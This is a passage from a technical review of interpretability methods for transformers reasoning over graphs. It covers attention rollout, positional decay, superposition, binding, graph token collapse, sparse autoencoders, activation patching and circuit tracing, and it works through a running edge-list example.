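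That is a large improvement, but the profiles are averages over many prompts. For five of the ten models, the attention matrices in the calculation contained only the mask and the built-in preference for nearby tokens, with nothing about the prompts' content. So the corrected rollout predicts how much influence a position usually has, not which edge influenced a particular answer. Biccari and colleagues also found that the rows of the rollout matrix became more alike with depth in models that estimate a person's age from blood chemistry and similar measurements. If the same happened with the edge list, rollout would attribute the vectors for 7 and 8 to nearly the same tokens, even though different edges lead to them. Biccari and colleagues therefore use rollout as a diagnostic of attention, not as a causal explanation.

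### Different weights with the same effect

Rollout treats each attention weight as an amount of information, but Brunner and colleagues showed that part of a set of weights may have no effect on the output. Suppose, for simplicity, that a head's value vectors are single numbers, and that three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The token with the most attention in the first case has the least in the second, yet the rest of the model receives the same output in both cases.

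The last token's attention weights can vary without changing a head's output whenever the text has at least two more tokens than the head's value vectors have dimensions. BERT's value vectors have 64 dimensions, and a serialized graph of 10 nodes takes roughly 200 tokens. For a head of that size, the weights could vary in at least 135 independent directions without changing the head's output.

Brunner and colleagues proposed subtracting the part of the attention weights that doesn't affect the output, and called the remainder "effective attention". In BERT's middle layers, this removed a large peak, similar to an attention sink, on the marker that separates sentences. The longer the text, the less the effective weights resembled the raw ones.

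The later paper *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) pointed out that this analysis starts from the finished weights and ignores how a head computes them. A head can produce only weights that its query and key vectors allow, so it may be unable to produce some of the alternatives. The paper found that how freely the weights can vary depends strongly on the size of the key vectors, and proposed making them smaller. The original result therefore probably overstates how many alternatives a head can produce, but it still shows that a large weight on an edge's tokens need not mean a large effect.

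### What is lost when a graph becomes a line

Everything so far applies to ordinary prose as well. Graphs add a problem of their own, because a prompt is a line and most graphs can't be laid out along a line with all neighbours close together. Graph bandwidth measures how bad this is. Put the nodes in some order and find the edge whose ends are furthest apart. The bandwidth is the smallest value that this largest gap can take:

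```
B(G) = min over orders π of  max over edges (u, v) of  |π(u) − π(v)|
```

A simple path has a bandwidth of 1, since each node can be placed next to its neighbours. A star, in which one hub is joined to every other node, has a much higher bandwidth. If the hub has 100 neighbours, the best order puts 50 on each side of it, so the outermost ones are 50 places away. No order does better, because only 98 of the 100 neighbours can fit within 49 places of the hub.

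The definition of bandwidth assumes that each node appears in one place. An edge list avoids long gaps by repeating the hub beside each neighbour, but the model then has to combine 100 mentions of the hub. Bandwidth matters most when each node has its own text, such as a paper's abstract, that appears only once in the prompt.

Loveland, Trivedi and colleagues calculate what these gaps cost in *Formalizing and Mitigating Structural Distortion in LLM Attention for Graph Reasoning*. Many language models represent position with rotary encoding, which splits the query and key vectors into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow, and turns it by an angle proportional to the token's position. If a pair turns by θ per position, its average contribution to the attention score between two tokens δ positions apart is multiplied by cos(δθ). The fast-turning pairs soon fall out of step, while the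 slow ones hardly change. Averaged over all pairs, the share of the score that survives is approximately

```
r(δ) = 1 − (ln δ + 0.577) / ln b
```

where b is a constant that sets how slowly the slowest pairs turn. With b = 10,000 and 50 tokens of text per node, neighbours on a path keep 0.51 of their score. The most distant neighbours in a 20-node star keep 0.26. For the hub with 100 neighbours, the gap is 2,500 tokens and the formula gives about 0.09. Each doubling of the distance costs another 7.5 percentage points.

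These figures depend on the assumption that all pairs matter equally. Wu and colleagues point to evidence that language models mainly use the slow pairs, and the slowest keeps 97% of its contribution even at 2,500 tokens. Even when direct attention between two tokens is weak, one can still influence the other through other tokens. For a related encoding that multiplies a weight by a fixed factor for each position of distance, Wu and colleagues show that the growing number of these indirect routes offsets the decay. If the factor is 0.61, the most influential token by their formula is about 5 positions back in a 4-layer model and about 48 back in a 32-layer model.

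Loveland and colleagues therefore also tested a real model, Qwen2.5-3B. Their prompts listed the nodes of small pieces of citation networks, each with its label and neighbours, and asked for the most common label among one node's neighbours. For each neighbour, they counted how many other tokens in the prompt received a higher attention score from the last token. This count is called the attention rank, and the best rank, 0, means that no other token scored higher. Neighbours further away in the prompt had worse ranks. When the model answered wrongly, ranks were worse at similar distances and worsened faster with distance. This fits the theory, though a hard question could cause both the worse ranks and the wrong answer.

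Their remedy, GaLA, changes the attention scores directly. In the first half of the layers, it adds a bonus to the score between tokens of different nodes, inversely proportional to the number of edges on the shortest path between the nodes. The bonus varies by head, and the model's own parameters stay fixed. The table shows accuracy before and after applying the version of GaLA that uses labelled examples to help choose heads.

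| Model | Most common label, Cora | Paper's topic, PubMed | Paper's topic, arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 83.3% → 90.4% | 77.5% → 82.5% | 35.6% → 36.8% |
| Ministral-3B | 69.3% → 87.9% | 74.4% → 74.1% | 19.6% → 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.4% → 93.2% | 86.3% → 87.7% | 46.8% → 47.2% |

The gains were large for the small models on the artificial task and mostly small on real papers, where a paper's text often reveals its topic. Giving the bonus to randomly chosen heads still raised Qwen2.5-3B from 83.3% to 87.8% on the first task, so the choice of heads mattered less than one might expect. The same model scored 94.2%, better than with GaLA, when allowed to write up to 512 tokens of reasoning, but this took roughly twenty times as long.

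It is less clear that GaLA works by undoing the decay. A separate program computes the shortest paths, so the bonus also gives the model information about the graph that it would otherwise have to work out. That could help even if all the neighbours were close together in the prompt. Giving the bonus only to neighbours far apart in the text, and then only to those close together, would help separate the two explanations.

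### Routes that carry almost nothing

Most of the 286 routes may not matter. Suppose that in each of four layers, the head at the relevant position gives 0.99 of its attention to one place. The single route through those four places then carries 0.99⁴, or 96%, of the flow, and all the others share the remaining 4%. Softmax still gives those routes some weight, but an explanation could ignore them. The number of routes is the same whether attention is concentrated or spread evenly, so it shows only that the causes could be hard to trace.

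Some tokens may have little effect on the answer by any route. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, prove that some different prompts can produce almost identical vectors at the last position, and show that language models can lose sensitivity to particular tokens. They relate this to over-squashing in graph neural networks, where information from many nodes has to fit into one vector. So although information has fewer routes through a graph neural network, each node's influence may still be impossible to trace.

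Dong and colleagues tested which routes carry useful information. They trained small transformers to memorize random labels, sort letters, and find the outermost points in a set. They defined a route's length as the number of layers in which it passes through a head instead of skipping the layer, and computed answers from a sample of routes of a given length. Routes of length 1 alone reached accuracies of roughly 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, respectively, while longer routes did little better than guessing. The sorting model had six layers of two heads, which gives 729 possible sequences of heads and skips, of which only 12 have length 1.

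If large language models behave the same way when reading graphs, far fewer routes are worth checking than the formula suggests. But the models tested were tiny, and none of the tasks involved following edges. Routes also interact, as Dong and colleagues note, because the attention weights along one route depend on the information other routes have delivered. An early head might bring information about node 4 to the question's tokens, which might make a later head attend to 5→7 instead of 6→8. The early route would then contribute almost nothing to the final sum of vectors, but the answer would still depend on it.

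## Why one internal vector can stand for many nodes and edges

Suppose an experimenter has traced every route into one vector and knows that the tokens for edges 4→5, 4→6 and 5→7 all contributed to it. To find out which edge a later attention head used, the experimenter still has to separate the three contributions, which may overlap in the same entries of the vector.

### Features as directions

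A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as "this token names node 4". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat each feature as a direction in the space of internal vectors. If feature i has direction W_i and strength x_i, the vector is a sum:

```
h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + x_3 W_3 + ...
```

A later layer can read feature i by taking the dot product of h with W_i. If the feature directions all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, this dot product is exactly the strength of feature i. But a space has only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. In superposition, a model stores more features than that, so some of their directions overlap.

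The simplest case with a clear picture is three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart. Let them stand for nodes 4, 5 and 6:

```
W_4 = (1, 0)     W_5 = (−0.5, 0.87)     W_6 = (−0.5, −0.87)
```

If only node 4 is active, the reading for node 4 is 1, but the readings for nodes 5 and 6 are −0.5 instead of 0. These false readings are called interference. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes them.

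| Active nodes | Vector h | Readings for 4, 5, 6 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 4 and 5 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With two active nodes, the readings identify the right ones, but at half strength. With three, their directions cancel and the vector is the same as if no node were active. Interference also complicates experiments, because adding W_5 to a vector to test the effect of node 5 also changes the readings for nodes 4 and 6.

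Each number in h is shared by more than one node. For example, the first number is 1 for node 4 and −0.5 for either of the others. Elhage and colleagues use superposition to explain polysemantic neurons, which each respond to several unrelated things.

A model can gain from this arrangement even though it causes errors. For a network without a ReLU, Elhage and colleagues write the loss, which training tries to reduce, roughly as

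```
L ≈ Σ_i I_i (1 − |W_i|²)²  +  Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_i · W_j)²
```

where I_i is the importance of feature i. The first sum is the cost of leaving features out, and the second is the cost of interference. With three equally important features (I = 1), storing two at right angles and dropping the third costs 1. The triangle costs 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, so dropping a feature is better. With a ReLU and only one feature active at a time, the negative interference costs nothing and the triangle's cost falls to 0.

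Elhage and colleagues found this pattern when they trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When every feature was always active, the networks kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

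Vectors in large models have far more dimensions. In Llama-2-7B they have 4,096, and two random directions in that space typically have a dot product of about 0.016 in size. If k other features are active at strength 1, the typical error in a reading is √(k/4096), which is 0.16 for 100 features and 0.49 for 1,000. Superposition therefore works well when few features are active at once, a condition that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also stresses. The vector for a token near the end of a long edge list may not meet this condition, because it can contain information about many edges.

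### Keeping the two ends of an edge together

A vector can confuse two graphs even if every feature has its own perpendicular direction. Suppose a model stores an edge by adding a vector s for its source to a vector t for its target. Two different sets of edges then give the same sum:

```
{4→5, 6→7}:   s_4 + t_5 + s_6 + t_7
{4→7, 6→5}:   s_4 + t_7 + s_6 + t_5
```

Node 7 can be reached from node 4 only in the second graph, but no later layer can use this vector to distinguish the two graphs. The vector records which nodes are sources and which are targets, but not which source connects to which target. This is an example of the binding problem.

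To keep the pairs, the code for an edge has to depend on both ends jointly. One solution is the tensor product representation, which *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) credits to work by Smolensky in 1990. It multiplies every number in the source vector by every number in the target vector, which gives a matrix for each edge, and then adds the matrices. With s_4 and t_5 both equal to (1, 0), and s_6 and t_7 both equal to (0, 1), the two graphs become

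```
{4→5, 6→7}:         5  7          {4→7, 6→5}:         5  7
                4 [ 1  0 ]                        4 [ 0  1 ]
                6 [ 0  1 ]                        6 [ 1  0 ]
```

Multiplying either matrix by s_4 picks out its top row, which is the vector for the node that 4 leads to. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes this step, called unbinding, as needing only simple linear operations. But with 100 nodes and perpendicular vectors, the matrix has 10,000 entries, more than twice the length of a vector in Llama-2-7B. To store the whole graph in one vector this way, a model would have to use superposition again.

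A language model can also leave the pairs in separate tokens and mark which tokens belong together. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes the binding-ID hypothesis, under which the model tags each pair with an ID and answers a question by matching IDs. If the hypothesis is right, subtracting the first pair's ID from the question's vector and adding the second's should make the model give the second pair's answer. But if the model simply adds IDs to the token vectors, they work only while the tokens stay separate. If a later head sums the tagged vectors of both edges, the IDs add up to the same total for either pairing, so the pairing is ambiguous again.

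Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested how nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters find the right partner. In one example, the original prompt pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks what Tim loves. A second prompt pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks about Ann. The experimenters copied the last token's vector from the second prompt into the model's run on the first, and the new answer indicated what the vector contained:

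- "Jam" means that it pointed to the second pair in the list.
- "Ale" means that it contained the name Ann, which the model then looked up in the original list.
- "Pie" means that it pointed directly to the answer.

All three mechanisms occurred. With lists of 20 groups, Gemma 2 2B relied almost entirely on position for the first and last groups, but position alone explained only about 20% of its behaviour for the middle groups. A formula combining all three mechanisms predicted the models' next-token probabilities with 95% agreement.

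If models treat edges in the same way, they may use one method to retrieve 4→5 from the top of an edge list and another to retrieve it from the middle. The causal mask prevents the token for 4 in 4→5 from holding information about 5, so a model can't find which node leads to 5 by matching 5 against the contents of 4's vector. Gur-Arieh and colleagues say this is why models need a direct pointer.

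Edge lists are harder than these prompts in one respect, because each name and food appeared only once in a list, whereas node 5 is the target of one edge and the source of another. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) studies texts that are closer to a knowledge graph, in which each attribute is tied to both an entity and a relation. A linear formula with a few components could recover the positions of both the entity and the relation in the text almost perfectly from the attribute's vector. So language models can combine several pieces of information in one vector and still keep them distinguishable.

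### Nodes merged before the language model starts

Graph language models often do some of this mixing before the language model receives any input, as TEA-GLM does with its five tokens. In *Agentic Graph Token Reasoning* (2026), a graph neural network turns any part of a graph, from a single node to a large neighbourhood, into the same number of tokens. G-Retriever (2024) goes furthest. It retrieves part of a graph, computes a vector for each node, and projects the average of these vectors into a single graph token. The prompt also contains the retrieved part as text.

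Averaging makes it impossible to trace the token back to a node from inside the language model. Suppose nodes A and B have the vectors (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the answer depends on the first number. The average is (2, 2), and its first number comes entirely from A. In another graph the two vectors are swapped, so the first number comes from B, but the average is still (2, 2). The language model receives the same token and performs the same computation for both graphs, so any method that examines only the language model must give them the same explanation, which will be wrong about the node in at least one of them.

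An experimenter can learn more by including the graph encoder in the test, for instance by deleting node A, recomputing the token and checking the answer. This measures node A's effect on the whole system, but the deletion also changes the vectors of A's neighbours and the number of nodes in the average. Giving each node its own token doesn't remove the problem either, because after four rounds of message passing a node's token also contains information about nodes up to four steps away.

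Grover, Giaretta and colleagues (2026), in *Is One Token All It Takes?*, tested whether representing a graph with more tokens helps. Using Llama-2-7B, they compared one averaged token, about eight tokens chosen or merged by different methods, and one token for every node. On WebQSP, a set of questions about a large knowledge graph, every method scored between 69.2% and 71.8% when the language model's parameters stayed fixed. Choosing nodes at random scored 71.6%.

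The model could still read the graph as text, so this doesn't show that one token is enough. Without the text, the score for the version with a token for every node fell from 71.4% to 56.7%. On ExplaGraphs, where the graphs have about five nodes and the model judges whether an argument supports a claim, its score rose slightly, from 87.3% to 88.3%. The tests also provide little evidence about edges. An encoder that ignored edges scored 71.2% on WebQSP, compared with 70.7% for a similar one that used them.

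A simpler explanation for the equal scores may be that G-Retriever's projector makes the tokens for different graphs nearly identical. In *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting*, Di Francesco, Jain and colleagues (2026) compared graphs using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity between graphs was between 0.42 and 0.69 before the projector and between 0.985 and 0.998 after it.

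Part of the cause seems to be the sigmoid function in the projector, which maps every number to a value between 0 and 1. Inputs near zero all become roughly 0.5, which would give every graph's token a large common part. When Di Francesco and colleagues fed very different graph vectors into an untrained projector, the similarity of its outputs was 0.987 with a sigmoid and 0.091 with GELU, another function. Replacing the sigmoid was not enough, because the similarity was still 0.914 when they trained the encoder and a GELU projector together on the answers, probably because the text already supplied the information needed to answer.

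Di Francesco and colleagues also reran three of the pooling methods that Grover and colleagues had tested, and found similarities above 0.999 both between questions and among the tokens for a single question. Eight such tokens are nearly eight copies of one vector, which would explain why adding tokens made little difference.

### Lost information and information that is hard to read

If two graphs produce the same mixed vector, as with the sums of edges above, that vector can't distinguish them. The answer can then depend on their difference only through some other part of the prompt, such as the graph's text. If the vectors differ, the difference between the graphs may be hard to see, but a later layer may still be able to recover it, as the ReLU does when one node of the triangle is active. Mixing can also be useful, since a vector that stands for a set of reachable nodes carries all of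 them forward at once.

High similarity between the tokens for different graphs doesn't prove that information about the graphs was lost. On WebQSP, the part of G-Retriever's token that varied between graphs was 5.7% as long as the part common to all graphs. But the whole token was about 29 times as long as a typical word's vector, so the varying part was about 1.7 times as long as a word's vector.

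Di Francesco and colleagues trained a linear map from tokens to a numerical summary of each graph's text, then ranked all the graphs in a held-out set by how well their summaries matched the map's output. On SceneGraphs, which has questions about objects in images, the correct graph had a median rank of 248, compared with 500 for a constant token. So even these nearly identical tokens contained some information about the graph. Failing this test would be weaker evidence that the information is missing, because it may be present in a form that a linear map can't extract.

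The language model may also ignore information that a linear map can extract. Di Francesco and colleagues devised a training method that kept the tokens distinct. On ExplaGraphs, the correct graph's median rank improved to 41, compared with 139 for a constant token, but computing the token from the wrong graph had no measurable effect on accuracy. With Qwen2.5-3B and the original method, the tokens were nearly identical, with a similarity of 0.998, but using the wrong graph lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. An experimenter therefore has to check separately whether a token varies, what it contains and whether the model uses it.

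*Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models* found a similar gap between the information in the tokens and the information the model uses. A graph neural network could predict a graph's edges from LLaGA's tokens about as well as from the vectors before projection, so most information about the edges had survived projection. An attack then changed edges at each node, up to the number the node originally had. The results on PubMed depended on whether the prompt also contained the node's text.

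| Model | Node's text in the prompt | Original accuracy | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain graph neural network | No language model | 80.9% | 23.6% |
| LLaGA | No | 92.1% | 60.3% |
| GraphGPT | Yes | 80.7% | 80.5% |
| TEA-GLM | Yes | 79.5% | 79.2% |

GraphGPT and TEA-GLM, which had the text, hardly depended on the edges. LLaGA did depend on them, but when the instruction asked for the least likely category instead of the most likely, it repeated its original correct answer about 97% of the time. It may have learned a fixed mapping from tokens to categories. If so, the edges causally affect its answers, even though the question doesn't change how it uses the tokens.

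### Separating the features with sparse autoencoders

Where information is only hard to read, researchers can try to separate it. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild a model's internal vector h from a long list of features, most of which are zero. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write it as

```
z    = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)
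ĥ    = W_dec z + b_dec
loss = |h − ĥ|² + α × (penalty on active features)
```

Here z lists the feature strengths, σ is a function that keeps these strengths sparse and non-negative, and ĥ is the rebuilt vector. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. For the triangle, a perfect autoencoder would learn the three directions and describe (1, 0) as "node 4, strength 1". It could not recover three active nodes from (0, 0), because that vector does not preserve the information.

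The rebuilt vector usually differs from the original, and the error h − ĥ may contain something the model uses. Some autoencoders allow only a fixed number of active features, such as 20 in the Gemma 2 2B experiments in *Aligned Training* (2026). If a token's vector contained separate features for 50 edges, a list of 20 active features would leave out at least 30 of them. Even a complete list might not identify the edges. If the features were "source 4", "target 5", "source 6" and "target 7", the list would be the same for both graphs in the binding example.

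The features an autoencoder learns also depend on its random starting values. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in those values. With about 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up the vectors rather than as a complete list of what the model uses.

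Gerasimov and colleagues give a less pessimistic account. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though most features reappeared in either nearly all runs or almost none. They found that removing unstable features damaged the rebuilt vectors and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable features to allow for how rarely those were active.

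Unstable features also tended to lie in the same region of space from run to run. This suggests the autoencoders often found the same information but divided it along different axes. Choosing features that recurred across runs made the autoencoders more stable, and they rebuilt the vectors about as well. *Aligned Training* reports that changing the training method improved agreement between runs.

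Edge lists may still be a bad case for autoencoders. Automatic descriptions of the unstable features, those that change between runs, mentioned word fragments 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones, and the unstable features were active less often. A feature for one node's number in an edge list would also be rare and tied to the exact characters, so it might be unstable too.

A sensible description of a feature doesn't show that the model uses it. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Heap and others that autoencoders can yield plausible descriptions even for untrained transformers with random weights. The label "edge from node 4" is therefore only a hypothesis until someone changes the feature and observes the answer. The same applies to features from transcoders, which imitate a layer's computation instead of rebuilding a vector.

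## The view that experiments on a model's internals can recover its reasoning

Explaining answers by changing a model's internal values has worked best so far on small transformers trained only on graph problems, where researchers have reconstructed a search almost step by step. It is much less certain that the same methods work on a large language model reading an edge list.

### Activation patching

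Activation patching needs two prompts with different answers. Take the edges 4→5, 5→7, 4→6 and 6→8 again, and ask for the next node on the path from 4 to 7. The answer is 5. If the goal is 8 instead, the answer is 6. The experimenter runs the model on the first prompt and saves an internal value, such as the vector at the last position after layer 3. The experimenter then runs the model on the second prompt, overwrites the same vector with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers continue from there. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, measure the effect with a logit difference:

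```
LD(r, r') = Logit(r) − Logit(r')
```

A logit is the model's score for a possible next token before softmax. Here r is 5, the answer to the first prompt, and r' is 6, the answer to the second. Suppose the logit of r minus the logit of r' is +4 in an ordinary run on the first prompt and −4 in one on the second. If the patch raises the difference on the second prompt to +3, the vector carries most of what made the answers differ. If the difference stays near −4, the deciding information reaches the output by another route.

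The choice of prompts limits what the test can find. These two prompts differ only in the goal, which comes after the edges. Because of the causal mask, the vectors at the edge tokens are identical in both runs, so swapping them has no effect, even if the model relies on them all. To test the edges, the experimenter needs a second prompt with different edges, such as 5→8 and 6→7 in place of 5→7 and 6→8.

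### A model that climbs from the goal

Brinkmann and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters and one attention head per layer on 150,000 random trees of 16 nodes. Each prompt listed the edges in shuffled order, then named the goal, a node at the tip of a branch, followed by the root. The model had to write the path from the root to the goal. It wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

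The four edges of the example also form a tree, with 4 at the root. According to Brinkmann and colleagues, a model like theirs would find the path to 7 as follows:

1. In layer 1, the head copies the source of each edge to its target, so the vector for the 7 in 5→7 also contains 5. The model also copies the goal, 7, to the last position.
2. In layer 2, the head at the last position looks for the edge that ends in 7 and copies its source, 5.
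3. In layer 3, the head looks for the edge that ends in 5 and copies its source, 4.

The last position now contains the chain from 4 to 7, and the model can write 5. Each layer after the first climbs one edge, so six layers can climb five edges. A node in a tree has only one parent, so the climb never involves a choice and doesn't use the edge 6→8.

Brinkmann and colleagues first checked this account with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to extract information from a vector. A probe could hardly identify an edge from the vector at its target before layer 1, with an F1 score of 0.11 out of 1, but the score rose to 1.00 after that layer. The score from the vector at the edge's source was only 0.19 after layer 1, as expected with a causal mask.

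To test whether the model uses this information, Brinkmann and colleagues used causal scrubbing, a form of patching that tests a claim about what an internal value means. If the layer 2 head writes only "the node above the goal is 5", its output should be interchangeable with its output on any other tree where 5 is above the goal, however different the rest of that tree is. They swapped outputs between such trees and calculated how much of the model's performance survived:

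```
recovered = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)
```

L is the loss, measured for the altered model, for random guessing and for the original model. A result of 1 means the swap did not increase the loss, and 0 means the altered model did no better than random guessing. For paths of up to five edges, the result was close to 1. This is stronger evidence than an attention map or a probe can give, because the swap would have lowered the result if a head also carried other information the answer depended on.

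On longer paths, the account still fitted the first four layers but not the last two. For these paths, the model also climbs from several other nodes at once. It stores the partial paths at tokens with no useful content of their own, such as commas, and joins them at the last position where they overlap. When Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the vectors at these tokens with vectors from other trees, nothing changed for paths of up to four edges and very little changed for five, but longer paths were strongly affected. A comma that receives a lot of attention may therefore hold part of the route.

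The model also uses a heuristic that raises the scores of the current node's children unless they are leaf nodes. This is sensible when the goal is still far away. A correct answer on a long path may therefore come partly from stored paths and partly from this heuristic.

Two features of the experiment made the analysis easier than it would be for a language model. Each node had one token as the source of an edge and a different token as the target, so the model didn't have to work out the node's role. The training prompts listed the edges in random order, but the analysis covered only prompts that listed them from the tips of the tree up to the root.

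### Rebuilding a search from attention

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) developed a method that doesn't require the experimenter to guess the algorithm beforehand. The model had to name the next node on a path from a start node to a goal. The graphs had up to 41 nodes and no cycles, but a node could have several parents, so the model sometimes had to choose between branches.

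The model was simplified to make it easier to study. It had six layers with one attention head each, 16 hidden dimensions and no causal mask. It also used one-hot embeddings, in which every node number and every position has its own entry in the input vector. The model therefore began with none of the overlap that superposition causes.

The method analyses one prompt at a time:

1. Run the model and record its attention weights and the score of its answer.
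2. In the last layer, take each weight from the last token in turn. Set it to zero and rerun the model, then raise it to the largest weight in its row and rerun again. Mark the weight as important if the answer's score falls by more than 0.4 in either case. (Raising a weight matters because some heads pass information through an unusually small one.)
3. Do the same in the earlier layers. There, also mark a weight as important if changing it noticeably changes an important weight in the last layer.
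4. For each important weight, find the parts of the input that made the two tokens match. Replace one node's number with an unused number, or blank out one position, while keeping the earlier attention weights fixed. If the match weakens, it depended on that node or position.
5. Rebuild the computation from the first layer, where each token has only its own number and position. Accept an attention step if the two tokens could already contain the information that step 4 found. The receiving token then holds the combined information. Discard any step that does not lead to the output.

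Suppose an important weight in the running example links the 5 in 4→5 to the 5 in 5→7. Replacing 5 in one of the two vectors would weaken the match, while replacing 8 would not. The experimenter can then describe the step as joining two edges that share node 5, without inferring this from how an attention map looks.

Saparov and colleagues found that the reconstructed steps fitted an algorithm they call path merging. The vector for each node stores a set of nodes that can be reached from it, or a set of nodes from which it can be reached. In each layer, attention joins this set to the set of a node at its edge. For a chain that runs from node 1 to node 9, the ideal version works like this:

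| After layer | Farthest node known to be reachable from 1 | Sets that the layer joined |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 to itself, 2 to itself |
| 2 | 3 | 1 to 2, 2 to 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 to 3, 3 to 5 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 to 5, 5 to 9 |

The distance can double with each layer because the model extends every node's set at the same time. By the time node 1's set reaches node 5, node 5's set already reaches node 9. The tree model climbs one edge per layer, so it would need eight layers to cover the same chain.

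A later proof supports the idea that depth can have this effect. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) shows that a transformer with k layers, where k is at least 3, can search 1 + 2^(k−3) edges ahead. That is 9 edges for six layers and 33 for eight. The first layer in their construction copies information from the preceding token, much as the first layer of Brinkmann and colleagues' model learned to do. This part of the proof shows that suitable weights exist but does not show that training will find them.

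Saparov and colleagues applied their method to 2,000 prompts. They counted a prompt as explained if every node on the path had an unbroken series of merges from its own token to the last token of the last layer. Path merging explained almost all the prompts for the trained models. The method did not find path merging in a model with random weights, so it doesn't simply find merges everywhere.

On an explained prompt, the model carried out path merging but may have done other things too. The analysis discards attention steps that are neither merges nor copies from nodes connected to the start or the goal, so it could miss a second method running alongside, as Saparov and colleagues acknowledge. Many of the merges also failed to join the largest sets available, so the model's path merging was less tidy than the version in the table. A model trained on problems that required looking up to 12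 steps ahead could manage 13 and 14 steps, but no more.

Some small models learn methods other than path merging. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) studied two-layer models that find shortest paths in graphs of up to 10 nodes. They found that the models place edges in a kind of map and choose the next node by distance on it. A program written to do the same scored 99.32%, compared with 99.42% for the model. *Discovering Mechanisms in Tokenized Graph Transformers* (2026) reports that another small model judges whether a node is in a ring by gathering evidence about nodes outside rings, and has no circuit that detects cycles.

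A large language model may not have learned path merging either. Saparov and colleagues' model learned to search reliably only when they balanced the training graphs so that shortcuts didn't work. When they trained it on ordinary random graphs, where the goal was usually one or two steps away, accuracy was already low when the goal was five steps away. As graphs grew larger, the model learned the task in fewer training runs, and making these small models bigger did not help. Nobody balances ordinary text this way, so a language model may well combine some searching with shortcuts that happen to work.

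### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Patching a whole vector shows whether the vector matters, but not which of the edges mixed in it was responsible. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic approach this problem by working with features instead of whole vectors.

Their main tool is the transcoder, a trained substitute for a feed-forward layer. It receives the same input as the layer and tries to produce the same output, but does so through a long list of features, few of which are active at once. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one:

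```
a_l = JumpReLU(W_enc,l x_l)
ŷ_l = W_dec,1→l a_1 + W_dec,2→l a_2 + ... + W_dec,l→l a_l
```

Here x_l is the residual stream at layer l, a_l is the list of strengths of the features that read from that stream, and ŷ_l is the approximation of the feed-forward layer's output. JumpReLU sets every strength below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the difference between ŷ_l and the real output, and penalizes active features.

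For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues replace the feed-forward layers with the transcoder and hold the attention weights fixed at the values the original model computed. They also fix the factors that the model uses to rescale its vectors. The total input to each feature is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier features and tokens:

```
contribution(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)
```

The weight w is constant for that prompt. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows from the tokens of the prompt, through the features, to the answer. Suppose a feature that makes the model more likely to write "5" has a total input of 2.0. Of that, 0.9 might come from a feature for the edge 4→5, 0.8 from one for 5→7 and 0.1 from one for 4→6.

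The remaining 0.2 might come from an error node. A transcoder never reproduces a layer's output perfectly, so Ameisen and colleagues add the missing part back to make the final output match the original model's. No arrows lead into an error node, so its origin is unknown.

An attribution graph describes the substitute model, so Ameisen and colleagues test it by changing features in the original model. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, the graph showed one route that computed the last digit and others that estimated the size of the sum. When they reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 39 and 59. Reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although the same logic would predict 92. The graph could be used to predict which digit would change, but not exactly how.

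### An edge that the model remembers

Dai, Lo and colleagues (2025) make the most direct use of attribution graphs on edge lists in *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing*. They trained small five-layer transformers on edge lists, then trained transcoders on those transformers. One of their prompts asks for the path used throughout this example, from 4 through 5 to 7. When the model was about to write 5, the attribution graph showed it merging the edges 4→5 and 5→7.

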